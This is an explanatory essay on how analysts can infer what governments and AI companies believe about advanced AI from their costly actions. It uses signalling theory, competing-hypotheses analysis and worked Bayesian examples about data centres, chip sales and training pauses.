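# How to infer what states and companies believe about advanced AI from what they do

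## The beliefs in question and the kinds of evidence for them

Diplomats, intelligence analysts and economists have long inferred what others believe from what they do. An observer who has reason to distrust the statements of a government or company studies its actions and what it gave up to take them. The method suits advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because the governments and companies that build or buy it make very large claims about it, and many of them gain money or influence when others accept those claims.

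On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies asked for limits on their own technology. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed principles for legislation to slow the most advanced work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). "Maybe we should believe them," wrote VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *AI leaders beg*, a column for the news site Axios. The column also quoted David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory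 capture", meaning that firms shape rules to their own advantage, in this case rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Others accepted the warning but thought the remedy too weak, including Representative Greg Casar, who called for an outright ban, as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). These observers drew different conclusions from the same texts, so the texts alone could not establish what the executives believed.

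### Four beliefs

The *superweapon belief* holds that whoever first has sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage over rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They attribute the claim to Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), but doubt it because the holder would also have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to a bearable level. President Donald Trump came close to expressing the belief in September 2026, when he rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge. However, those words fit a belief in a lasting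 military advantage and a belief in a very large market about equally well.

The *general-purpose belief* is that AI resembles electricity or computing, so advantage comes from broad adoption over years. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) partly expressed this belief when it put the risks of the systems of that time on a level with "other Internet technologies", though the comparison did not cover national advantage. The same text described superintelligence as more powerful than any earlier technology. OpenAI was therefore applying one belief to existing systems and another to future ones, so an analyst who attributes a belief to anyone has to specify which systems it is about.

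The *hazard belief* is that advanced AI may escape control or cause catastrophe, whoever owns it. Amodei's essay states it, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from 2023, states it more bluntly (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means systems generally smarter than humans). OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would be glad if people who think the risks are fictitious turned out to be right, but that the company would "operate as if these risks are existential."

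Last, the *limited-impact belief* is that AI is a product to sell, with modest strategic importance. Full statements of this belief are harder to find. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* comes close. It cites US general William Westmoreland's 1969 prediction of battlefields with almost instant, automated targeting, and suggests that this future may be "always somehow just around the bend". But its doubt is limited to the battlefield, and it expects automation to spread through command, logistics and training. Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason not to publish this belief even if they hold it, so their conduct is a better place to look for it.

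An actor can hold more than one of the four beliefs. The superweapon and limited-impact beliefs exclude each other, but the hazard belief is compatible with either the superweapon or the general-purpose belief. Amodei argues for slowing down but rejects a halt in the same essay, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems to combine the hazard belief with something close to the superweapon belief.

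Rivals need to know which belief a state holds because it affects the risk of war. Patell and Guest argue that foreign governments might consider preventive action against the United States if they *perceived* its AI programme as a threat to their survival, even if AI could not actually give it an advantage that large. Long before modern AI, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that a country is especially likely to strike if it thinks it can win at once, sees little chance of a good diplomatic settlement and expects its military position to worsen. A lagging state that holds the superweapon belief has an extreme form of that last expectation. It has much less reason to expect this under the general-purpose belief, because slow adoption would give it time to catch up.

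Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know about unreleased systems, and, as the Georgetown University think tank CSET points out, private firms' motives may diverge from those of the state in which they are based. When a developer asks for strict rules, the appropriate response depends on whether it fears the technology or wants to burden competitors. Investors' returns depend on management's future choices. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and a shareholder would want to know whether that will continue. If executives privately held the limited-impact belief while promising a transformed economy, the shareholder would be overpaying.

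### What talk can convey

*Cheap talk* is a statement that an actor can make without giving anything up and without being penalized if it is false. One common view in international relations is that observers should ignore it. The reasoning, given in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), is that actors with benign and malign intentions can equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so the action does not help observers tell them apart.

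The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, reached a less sweeping answer. In their model, a sender knows a number that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects the welfare of both. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true number. Under some further assumptions, the message is more informative and the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

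For example, suppose that a developer knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger. The developer wants them stricter by 0.1, because strict rules also hurt its smaller competitors. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the rules it gets and the rules it wants. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each, so exact reporting cannot last. Reporting only "low" or "high" can last. The developer reports "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the regulator sets the rules at the midpoint of the reported interval, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the developer wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport.

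The warning "high" is true in this example, but it covers seven-tenths of the scale. If the gap in interests shrinks to 0.05, the two sides can sustain three distinct messages. If it is 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information. The regulator is never fooled, because it knows the developer's bias and allows for it. Real audiences often have to guess the bias, so cheap talk can mislead them.

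MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* show that a sender can reveal everything when its interests are identical to the receiver's, but that its message conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed. The economist Thomas Schelling had already noted this contrast in 1960. The notes also cover a sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth is. In equilibrium, such a sender must be indifferent among all the messages it actually sends. For example, if a founder cared only about a high share price and one story about AI reliably raised it more than another, he would tell that story regardless of what he believed. Investors who understood this would stop paying more for the shares because of the story.

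How much a statement is worth as evidence depends on its audience and on the question it is used to answer. A chief executive who warns his own security staff about a model needs them to act on accurate information. The same warning to a legislature that is writing rules for his competitors is weaker evidence of what he believes, though it may still count for something.

### Costly signals and indices

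When interests diverge too far for talk to be credible, a *costly signal* still can be. This is an act or statement, meant for an audience, whose cost makes it unattractive to someone who lacks the belief or intention it conveys. The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), which *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) places among the earliest work in the field.

Spence imagined an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants in one group are worth 1 to the employer and those in the other are worth 2. Education doesn't change these values in his example, but a quantity *y* of it costs the less productive applicants *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Whether education reveals productivity then depends on the amount the employer requires.

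| Education required | Less productive worker: pay minus cost if educated | More productive worker: pay minus cost if educated | Who gets educated, given that anyone can have 1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | No one |

The signal separates the two groups only when the bar lies between 1 and 2. Below that range, both groups pay for education and the employer learns nothing, even though everyone has borne a real cost. The information comes from the difference in cost between the groups. A company's billion-dollar outlay is therefore weak evidence of its beliefs if a company with quite different beliefs would have found the same outlay equally worthwhile.

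Two of Spence's remarks apply directly to AI. He noted that education may bring other returns, such as enjoyment or status, which should be counted. Likewise, a safety measure that also pleases customers is a smaller sacrifice than it looks. He added that a characteristic may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, holding back a product might help distinguish the hazard belief from the limited-impact belief without showing whether the company also holds the superweapon belief. Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, so signalling costs take its place. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government, however, face the same audiences year after year, so a false statement can hurt them later. CSET defines costly signals in terms of such losses, which may be political, reputational or monetary and which the sender suffers if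 it backs down.

Jervis, writing about diplomacy, distinguished signals from *indices* in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, an actor can produce signals of its intentions "on the cheap", whereas indices are too costly, or too integral to the actor's basic make-up, to fake. Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. Spence borrowed Jervis's terms but defined them differently. His signals are traits an applicant can alter, such as education, and his indices are traits the applicant can't, such as age. Spence's version is more useful here because it separates indices from both cheap talk and costly signals, which gives three kinds of evidence instead of two. Actors direct cheap talk and costly signals at an audience. An index is evidence that an observer trusts because the actor seems unable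 to manipulate it, such as a private memorandum that its author never expected outsiders to read.

The word "seems" matters in that definition because observers with different theories can disagree about what counts as an index. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest in a rival state. An observer who thinks that leaders start wars to distract the public will treat unrest as an index of aggressive plans, while one who rejects that theory will not. Similarly, large purchases of computing hardware are evidence of the superweapon belief only to someone who also thinks that a believer in gradual adoption would buy less. Indices can also become less reliable over time. Once executives expect a court or a journalist to read their memos, they can start writing for that reader.

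### Belief, intention and truth

An actor's belief is what it thinks AI will do, and its intention is what it plans to do about that. Whether the belief is true is a separate question. People who argue about AI companies often confuse the three.

The same belief can support opposite intentions. A government convinced that the first holder of advanced AI will dominate might race for it, propose a treaty or sabotage the leader. Patell and Guest write that America's adversaries may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use it to threaten their survival. Evidence on the first two questions does not answer the third. Washington could persuade Beijing that the United States holds the superweapon belief while leaving Beijing unsure what it plans to do, which is arguably the most dangerous combination.

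Conduct is also imprecise evidence of belief, because people act on possibilities that they think unlikely. OpenAI's leaders could have promised in 2023 to operate *as if* the risks were existential whether they thought disaster was nearly certain or unlikely but worth taking seriously. An expensive precaution shows that the hazard influenced the decision, but not how probable the decision-makers thought it was, unless we also know how bad they thought it would be.

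Sincere beliefs can be wrong. Developers see models that outsiders do not, so their sincere alarm is some evidence that the alarm is warranted. How strong that evidence is depends on their competence and judgement, which sincerity does not establish. Mistaken beliefs are still worth identifying because they can start a war or move a market.

### Whose belief

The actors are AI firms, their leaders and staff, government agencies and heads of government. "The company believes" and "the state believes" are shorthand, and sometimes misleading. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei, looking at much the same systems, thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He and these employees may all hold the hazard belief but disagree about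 where the danger lies.

Beliefs can also differ between institutions within a government. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. Her evidence best fitted the thesis that political leaders and intelligence agencies rely on different indicators. Leaders tend to favour vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and to interpret it in light of what they already expect. Intelligence agencies give priority to military inventories, which they have long experience in counting. She studied judgments of adversaries, not technologies, but a similar divide probably applies to AI. A president who has met AI executives and an agency that counts chips could form different beliefs about the industry.

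Outsiders often miss such divisions. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military analysts interpreting AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, treated the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Patell and Guest also warn that a state's preferences can change when its personnel change or when the same people change their aims.

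An analyst should therefore attribute each belief to a person or an office at a particular date, and ask who had the power to decide on the act in question. If a chief executive postpones a release against his sales team's advice, the delay is evidence about his beliefs. If an agency drafts a budget and a legislature then doubles it, the budget is evidence about both groups, and possibly about two different beliefs.

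## Stating rival beliefs and asking which acts tell them apart

Once an analyst has settled whose belief is in question, the next step is to write down what that person or office would probably do under each of the four beliefs. The analyst should make this list before looking closely at the actor's conduct, because people who start with the conduct tend to find what they already expected.

The officials whom Yarhi-Milo studied rarely agreed that an act was credible evidence of another state's intentions, even when the act was costly. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, quickly interpreted Soviet actions as hostile. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic, and even its invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did not change his mind. Under President Reagan, the defence secretary Caspar Weinberger still regarded the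 Soviet Union as expansionist despite Mikhail Gorbachev's costly concessions. British officials in the 1930s disagreed about what Germany's remilitarisation of the Rhineland meant, although it clearly violated the Treaty of Versailles.

Intelligence agencies relied on weapon counts where leaders relied on personal impressions, and their results were mixed. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated from the pace of German rearmament that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Seven months later the British military attaché in Berlin expected war in the autumn of 1939, which is when it came. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who had judged intentions correctly, and her three cases all concern Western democracies assessing undemocratic rivals. Still, her findings suggest that it helps to decide which acts matter before knowing which ones occurred, and to include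 acts that are hard to get information about. Otherwise, an analyst of AI who has good data on chip purchases will be tempted to answer every question with it.

Heuer gives a procedure for doing this in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles he wrote for use inside the CIA. He writes that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence fits it. Much of the evidence usually fits, but much of it also fits other answers. He recommends a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, asking how well one piece of evidence fits every hypothesis, before judging any hypothesis as a whole. According to Dhami et al. (2019), the intelligence community adopted structured techniques of this kind to help analysts think critically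 and avoid bias.

Heuer may have been too generous in calling the method "surprisingly effective". In one experiment, intelligence analysts who used it judged probabilities slightly less accurately than those who did not. Filling in the grid still requires good judgement, but the completed grid is a record that other people can check.

### A table of predictions

The table below lists eight acts and how likely each is under each belief. It assumes an actor near the front of the field that can carry out all of them. Each column treats one belief on its own, so the hazard column describes an actor that does not also hold the superweapon belief. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

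| Act | Superweapon belief | General-purpose belief | Hazard belief | Limited-impact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | Likely: more computing power means finishing sooner | Likely: wide adoption needs computing power | Possible: a worried developer may want to lead so as to influence safety | Possible: customers or investors may pay for them |
| Guarding model weights against spies | Likely: a theft could wipe out the lead | Possible: weights are trade secrets, but copying them does not bring adoption | Likely: a thief could run the model without safeguards | Possible: a product deserves ordinary protection |
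| Refusing sales to a rival | Likely: a sale could help the rival finish first | Unlikely: sales earn money and make the rival dependent | Possible: the rival may seem careless | Unlikely: refusal gives up revenue for little gain |
| Subsidising adoption | Possible: it builds the industry, but the race has first call on money | Likely: adoption is where the advantage comes from | Unlikely: wider use exposes more people to failures | Unlikely: modest benefits don't justify a large subsidy |
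| Publishing methods | Unlikely: rivals could catch up | Likely: shared methods speed up adoption | Possible: safety methods, but not ways to make models more capable | Possible: publicity and recruits may outweigh lost secrets |
| Pausing training | Unlikely: a rival could finish first | Unlikely: delay does little harm but brings no benefit | Likely after a warning sign | Unlikely unless money runs short |
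| Seeking treaties to limit AI | Possible: an actor afraid of losing would want to stop the race | Unlikely: limits would slow useful adoption | Likely: a rival's accident could harm everyone | Unlikely: there is little worth limiting |
| Diverting top staff from products to the most advanced systems | Likely: winning matters more than present sales | Unlikely: products drive adoption | Possible: safety research may need them | Unlikely: products are the whole business |

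These entries are based on the definitions of the beliefs and some guesses about motives, and another analyst could defend different ones. They would also change with the actor's position. Patell and Guest suggest that governments afraid of an American decisive advantage might develop and deploy AI more and more recklessly to keep pace. For a lagging state, the superweapon column would therefore need entries for cutting corners on safety and for sabotage, and its entry on treaties would move from "possible" towards "likely".

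No single act in the table tells all the beliefs apart. Guarding weights separates the superweapon belief from the limited-impact belief, at least when the protection goes far beyond commercial practice, but it hardly separates the superweapon belief from the hazard belief. Publishing methods or pausing training would better separate those two. An analyst therefore has to know which two beliefs are in dispute before choosing which acts to look for.

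It also helps to define each act narrowly. "Publishing methods" could mean releasing a complete recipe for training a model or a short paper on testing one. If the analyst decides only afterwards which of these counts, either can support almost any belief. The list of rival beliefs needs similar care. Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possible hypotheses, and here it is easy to forget that the actor may have no settled belief and be copying its competitors.

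### From predictions to probabilities

Words such as "likely" are enough to fill in a table, but they don't show how far an act should move an estimate. Heuer suggests that an analyst can put a number in each cell instead, by asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. *Bayes' rule* then gives the size of the change. In the form set out in the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule*, part of a guide to forensic science, it reads:

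**odds after the act = likelihood ratio × odds before the act**

Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance in favour for every four against, or a probability of 20%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the act if the actor holds one belief, divided by its probability if the actor holds another. The second belief can be a group of beliefs, such as "anything except the superweapon belief". A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

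In a made-up example, an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a government holds the superweapon belief. The government then builds large data centres. The analyst thinks 90% of governments with the belief would do this, and 75% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.3, and the probability from 20% to 23%.

Suppose instead that the government refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival. The analyst thinks that 60% of governments with the belief would refuse, but only 10% of those without it. The ratio is 6, which raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. An act that few believers would take can be equally strong evidence. If 6% of governments with the belief would refuse and 1% of those without it would, the ratio is still 6.

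In the data-centre example, 90% of governments with the belief would build, but only 23% of governments that build have the belief. These two figures are easy to confuse, and the mistake is called *transposing the conditional*. According to the University of Dundee guide, lawyers know a version of it as the prosecutor's fallacy. Commentators on AI make this mistake whenever they argue that a company must expect to build a superweapon because it spends as a company with that expectation would.

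The 10% in the chip example is an average across governments with different beliefs. Suppose that, among governments without the superweapon belief, 60% hold only the general-purpose belief, 20% the hazard belief and 20% the limited-impact belief. If their chances of refusing sales are 5%, 30% and 5%, the weighted average is 10%, which gives the ratio of 6. The ratio is 12 against the general-purpose belief alone, but only 2 against the hazard belief alone. The refusal is therefore strong evidence for the superweapon belief over the belief that AI will resemble electricity, but much weaker evidence that the government wants to win rather than fears an accident in someone else's laboratory.

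Such numbers come mostly from judgement. The University of Dundee guide says that Bayes' rule leaves the choice of probabilities subjective but removes subjectivity from how new information should change them. This modest benefit lets two analysts who disagree find out whether they started from different odds or interpreted the act differently. The rule also shows which guess matters most, which in this example is the one about governments without the belief. If 30% of them would refuse the sale, instead of 10%, the ratio falls to 2 and the final probability to 33%. Yet analysts usually spend more effort imagining what a believer would do than what everyone else would do.

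Heuer's simplest way of scoring the grid is to count the evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis. He suggests that the hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely, though he calls the ranking rough. This method ignores how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. A far-fetched hypothesis, such as a secret plan that would explain everything a company does, can be consistent with all the evidence and still be improbable.

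### Why expense is not enough

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares weak evidence to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Building data centres is weak evidence in the same way, because the table lists it as at least possible under every belief. It can cost billions, which shows that the builder expects some return, but that return could be a decisive military advantage, millions of subscribers or a higher share price. As with Spence's job applicants, the expense is evidence of a particular belief only if it separates those who hold the belief from those who don't. How much the actor gives up, after subtracting what it gains in other ways, is a separate calculation.

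The superweapon belief makes a state's sacrifices especially hard to interpret. Patell and Guest point out that a decisive advantage could be so valuable that an aggressive state would make large sacrifices to appear restrained, then exploit the advantage once it had one. They add that if advanced AI brought enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today could seem trivial later. They are writing about intentions, but the point also applies to beliefs. A government that expected to gain a decisive advantage within a few years might accept a burdensome treaty because it did not expect to be bound for long. Signing would therefore be only weak evidence against the superweapon belief.

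A pause in training can be evidence for one belief and against another. An actor that fears losing control of a system has a direct reason to stop. An actor that thinks the first to finish wins everything has a strong reason to continue, because a rival may use the time to overtake it. An actor can hold both beliefs, so the analyst has to treat the combination as a separate hypothesis.

| What the company believes | Probability before the pause | Chance that such a company would pause | Probability after the pause |
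|---|---|---|---|
| Superweapon belief without hazard belief | 15% | 1% | 2% |
| Both | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Hazard belief without superweapon belief | 20% | 20% | 57% |
| Neither | 60% | 4% | 34% |

The analyst fills in the last column by multiplying the two figures in each row and dividing each product by the sum of the four products. The probability that the company holds the hazard belief, whether or not it also holds the superweapon belief, rises from 25% to 64%. The probability that it holds the superweapon belief falls from 20% to 9%, but the probability that it holds both rises slightly. If the company holds the superweapon belief, it most likely holds the hazard belief as well.

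The fall in the probability of the superweapon belief depends on the 1% in the first row, which can easily be too low. A company that thinks it is two years ahead loses little by stopping for a month. It might also stop because its rivals have agreed to do the same, or because it has discovered a spy and wants to protect its lead. The last row also matters, since companies with neither belief sometimes run short of chips or money. A long pause while competitors visibly carry on is better evidence against the superweapon belief than a short pause or one that everybody joins.

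### Acts with a common cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several acts is correct only if knowing that one act occurred doesn't change the probability of the others, both among actors who hold the belief and among those who don't. Acts by a single government or company often aren't independent in this way because one decision produced several of them.

Suppose that a government tightens the protection of model weights, stops chip sales to a rival and moves its best engineers to a central laboratory, all in the same month. An analyst gives each act a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the superweapon belief. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which raises the probability of that belief from 20% to 87%. The analyst then learns that all three measures came from one presidential order, which officials would carry out in full whatever the president's reasons. Suppose 30% of governments with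 the belief would issue such an order, as would 10% of those without it, perhaps to please voters who dislike the rival. Once the first measure has revealed the order, the other two add no evidence, so the whole package has a ratio of 30 divided by 10, or 3, and the probability rises only to 43%.

Real cases usually lie between these extremes. For each further act, the analyst can ask how much more probable the belief makes it, given what has already happened. If a legislature later holds its own hearings and votes its own money for the laboratory, the vote adds some evidence, but less than it would if the same advisers had not briefed the legislators. Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. Tight security alone may be ordinary commercial caution, and so may turning down one customer, but a company interested only in sales would rarely pay for tight security while giving up the revenue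 needed to fund it. The two acts together could therefore be stronger evidence than their separate ratios imply.

Evidence can also depend, less visibly, on the analyst's own assumptions. Yarhi-Milo found this in American intelligence estimates of the Soviet Union. The agencies made assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet military capabilities, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions, and did not always notice that this was circular. The same could happen with AI. If nobody outside a country knows how many advanced chips it has, an analyst might assume that its government is racing for superintelligence and so estimate a high number. That number would then look like evidence of a race. To avoid this, the analyst should check that each figure in the table was estimated without assuming the belief it is used to test.

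### Acts that do not happen

Heuer advises analysts to list what they should see if a hypothesis were true, and to note what is missing. When they are judging whether an adversary will attack, the preparations it has not made may matter more than the ones it has. Similarly, if a government declares that AI will decide the fate of nations but protects its best model with only ordinary office security, the missing protection is evidence against its holding the superweapon belief.

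The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the analyst would have been to see the act if it had occurred. Suppose, once more with invented numbers, that 75% of governments with the superweapon belief would start a crash programme to build advanced AI, compared with 10% of other governments. If an outsider would notice such a programme 80% of the time, the probability of seeing none is 40% under the belief and 92% without it. Seeing none would therefore lower a starting probability of 20% that a government holds the belief to 10%. If an outsider would notice the programme only 10% of the time, seeing none would lower that probability only to 19%.

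*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives four explanations for missing evidence: the event has not happened, it is not normally observable, the actor is concealing it, or nobody has looked. Only the first concerns the actor's conduct, and even then the reason may be unrelated to what the actor believes.

Incapacity is one such reason. A state that cannot buy advanced chips will not build a large cluster of them, whatever it thinks AI can do. The analyst should look instead for acts within its reach, such as trying to smuggle chips, paying its engineers to stay, or proposing a treaty that would hold back the leaders in AI. If a state could do these things but does none of them, that is some evidence that it holds the limited-impact belief.

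Delay can mislead in the same way. Governments budget by the year, and large data centres take years to plan and build, so a government that forms a belief in June may not have started building by December. But a minister can order a security review or cancel a sale within weeks, so acts like these should appear sooner. If they are missing too, it is less plausible that the government simply needs more time.

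Secrecy makes missing evidence harder to interpret. Heuer distinguishes an unproven hypothesis, which has no evidence for it, from a disproved one, which has positive evidence against it. He uses deception as his example. Signs of a well-planned deception should not be easy to find, so analysts should not dismiss the possibility for lack of evidence before searching systematically. This advice is sensible, but it also lets anyone who believes in a secret programme explain away missing evidence indefinitely. Analysts can limit this by stating in advance which signs should be hard to hide, such as electricity use, building permits or the sudden disappearance of well-known researchers from conferences. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of Heuer's book, recommends asking what would change one's mind and then looking for that information. If the answer is that an expected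 act doesn't happen, analysts should also set a date by which its absence will count as evidence against the hypothesis that predicted it.

### How easily an act can be faked

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, proposes assessing a signal by its *fakeability* as well as its cost. Fakeability is how easily the signal can be sent successfully when what it is supposed to show is not true. Her examples come from biology. A Thomson's gazelle that sees a predator may jump high into the air, which is difficult for an animal that isn't agile. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too, and the more that do, the less the colours deter predators.

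Most corporate statements of ethical principle are easy to fake, since a company needs little more than a writer and a website to publish them. Letting outside inspectors examine a training run whenever they choose is much harder to fake, provided that the inspectors are competent and see the real run. Heuer similarly suggests adding a scale to his grid of evidence and hypotheses for how easily someone could conceal, manipulate or fake each item of evidence, or how much they would gain by doing so.

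Rosenstock treats fakeability and cost as connected, because a signal that can be faked can stay informative if it is costly, as long as honest senders can still bear the cost. She cites a model that she and Cailin O'Connor published in 2018, in which players who have betrayed a partner can apologise before continuing to play. Cooperation could survive insincere apologies if apologising was costly or hard to fake, and either feature could substitute for the other. This required players to meet the same partners often enough, and some players to risk trusting an apology at the start. The first condition is plausible for AI companies and governments, since they deal with one another repeatedly.

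Fakeability has a serious limit as a guide to beliefs, however, because few acts require a particular belief about AI in the way that the gazelle's jump requires agility. The electricity a data centre draws is hard to fake and is good evidence that its machines are running, but it does not show whether their owner expects to dominate the world or to sell subscriptions. Rosenstock says that an observer cannot distinguish an honest promise of ethical conduct from an identical insincere one, because "intentions" cannot be detected. She also treats fakeability as a matter of degree. An analyst can use fakeability to decide whether an act happened as described, and then the likelihood ratio to decide what the act implies.

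Signals can also become weaker evidence once observers rely on them. Rosenstock connects this with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and with the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed the snakes. In the earlier example, 60% of governments with the superweapon belief and 10% of the others would refuse to sell chips to a rival. If voters and allies rewarded such refusals as proof of seriousness about AI, more governments without the belief would refuse. If half of them did, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2, and a refusal would be no better evidence than a data centre.

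## Working out what an act costs and how much belief it implies

In the examples so far, the analyst guessed how likely a government would be to refuse a chip sale or build a data centre. The analyst can constrain such guesses by calculating how strongly an actor would have to hold a belief for an act to be worth its cost.

### From net cost to minimum belief

Suppose that an actor gives a belief the probability *p*. The act costs *c*. It brings a side benefit *b*, such as revenue or votes, whether or not the belief is true, and a further gain *V* only if the belief is true. An actor who weighs average gains against costs goes ahead when

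**pV + b ≥ c**

which means that

**p ≥ (c − b)/V**

The difference *c − b* is the *net cost* of the act. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and expects customers to pay back $8 billion whatever happens, its net cost is $2 billion. The decision to build then implies only that *p* is at least 0.2% if *V* is $1 trillion, but at least 10% if *V* is $20 billion. If the company expected customers to pay back $10 billion or more, the decision would imply nothing about *p*.

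*V* is the gain from this particular act if the belief is true. Analysts can easily overstate it, because it is usually much less than the whole prize. Suppose that being first to build advanced AI is worth $1 trillion and that the data centre raises the company's chance of being first from 30% to 32%. The data centre then contributes 2% of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. Dividing the net cost of $2 billion by that figure gives the correct minimum belief, 10%. A commentator who divides it by the whole prize gets 0.2% and wrongly concludes that the company needs hardly any belief to justify its spending.

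The side benefit must be estimated just as carefully, because the net cost is often a small difference between two large numbers. With *V* at $20 billion, the minimum falls from 10% to 2.5% if customers would pay $9.5 billion, and rises to 20% if they would pay only $6 billion. What customers pay may also depend on whether the belief is true. If they would pay $8 billion if AI proves as powerful as the company hopes, but only $4 billion otherwise, the company builds when 28*p* + 4(1 − *p*) ≥ 10, which requires a *p* of at least 25%. An analyst who treated the $8 billion as certain would have put the minimum at only 10%.

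Some acts instead set a maximum on the probability, because the actor would regret them if the belief were true. Suppose a government lets a firm sell chips to a rival for a profit of $1 billion, and the sale would do $20 billion of harm if the superweapon belief were true. The government then gives the belief a probability of at most 5%. Declining an act can also set a maximum. If a company turns down the data centre when the net cost is $2 billion and *V* is $20 billion, its *p* is below 10%.

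A minimum of 10% does not separate a company that is 11% confident from one that is 99% confident. To tell believers from others, the analyst needs a net cost that only believers would pay. If believers give the belief the probability *p*₁ and others the lower probability *p*₀, the act separates them when

**p₀V < c − b ≤ p₁V**

If *V* is $20 billion, and believers put the probability at 50% and sceptics at 5%, an act distinguishes the two groups only if its net cost is more than $1 billion and at most $10 billion. Below that range both groups act, and above it neither does. Education separates job applicants in the same way in Spence's model. If *V* is $1 trillion, even the sceptics would pay up to $50 billion. As the stakes grow, an actor must therefore make a larger sacrifice to show that it is convinced and not just mildly worried.

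The condition assumes that everyone gets the same side benefit, which is often false. A large cloud company might expect $9.5 billion from ordinary customers and give the belief a probability of only 5%. With *V* at $20 billion, its expected gain is $10.5 billion, so it builds the $10 billion data centre. A start-up that is 30% confident but expects only $3 billion from customers has an expected gain of $9 billion, so it doesn't build, and it spends less on AI than the cloud company despite being more confident.

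All these amounts should be measured from the decision-maker's point of view. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, or from companies in other industries and countries. A chief executive spending shareholders' money, or a minister spending taxpayers' money, may personally bear only a small part of the published cost.

### Tying hands, sinking costs and two other ways to pay

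The formula works for acts that nobody intends as a message. If an actor wants to convince an audience, it also matters when the cost arises and whether the actor can still avoid it.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their threats and promises credible. They can *tie their hands* by ensuring that they would suffer for going back on their word later, for instance by announcing a threat or promise to voters who would punish a retreat. Or they can *sink costs* by paying at once for something like a troop mobilisation. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send it and then fail to respond when challenged. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

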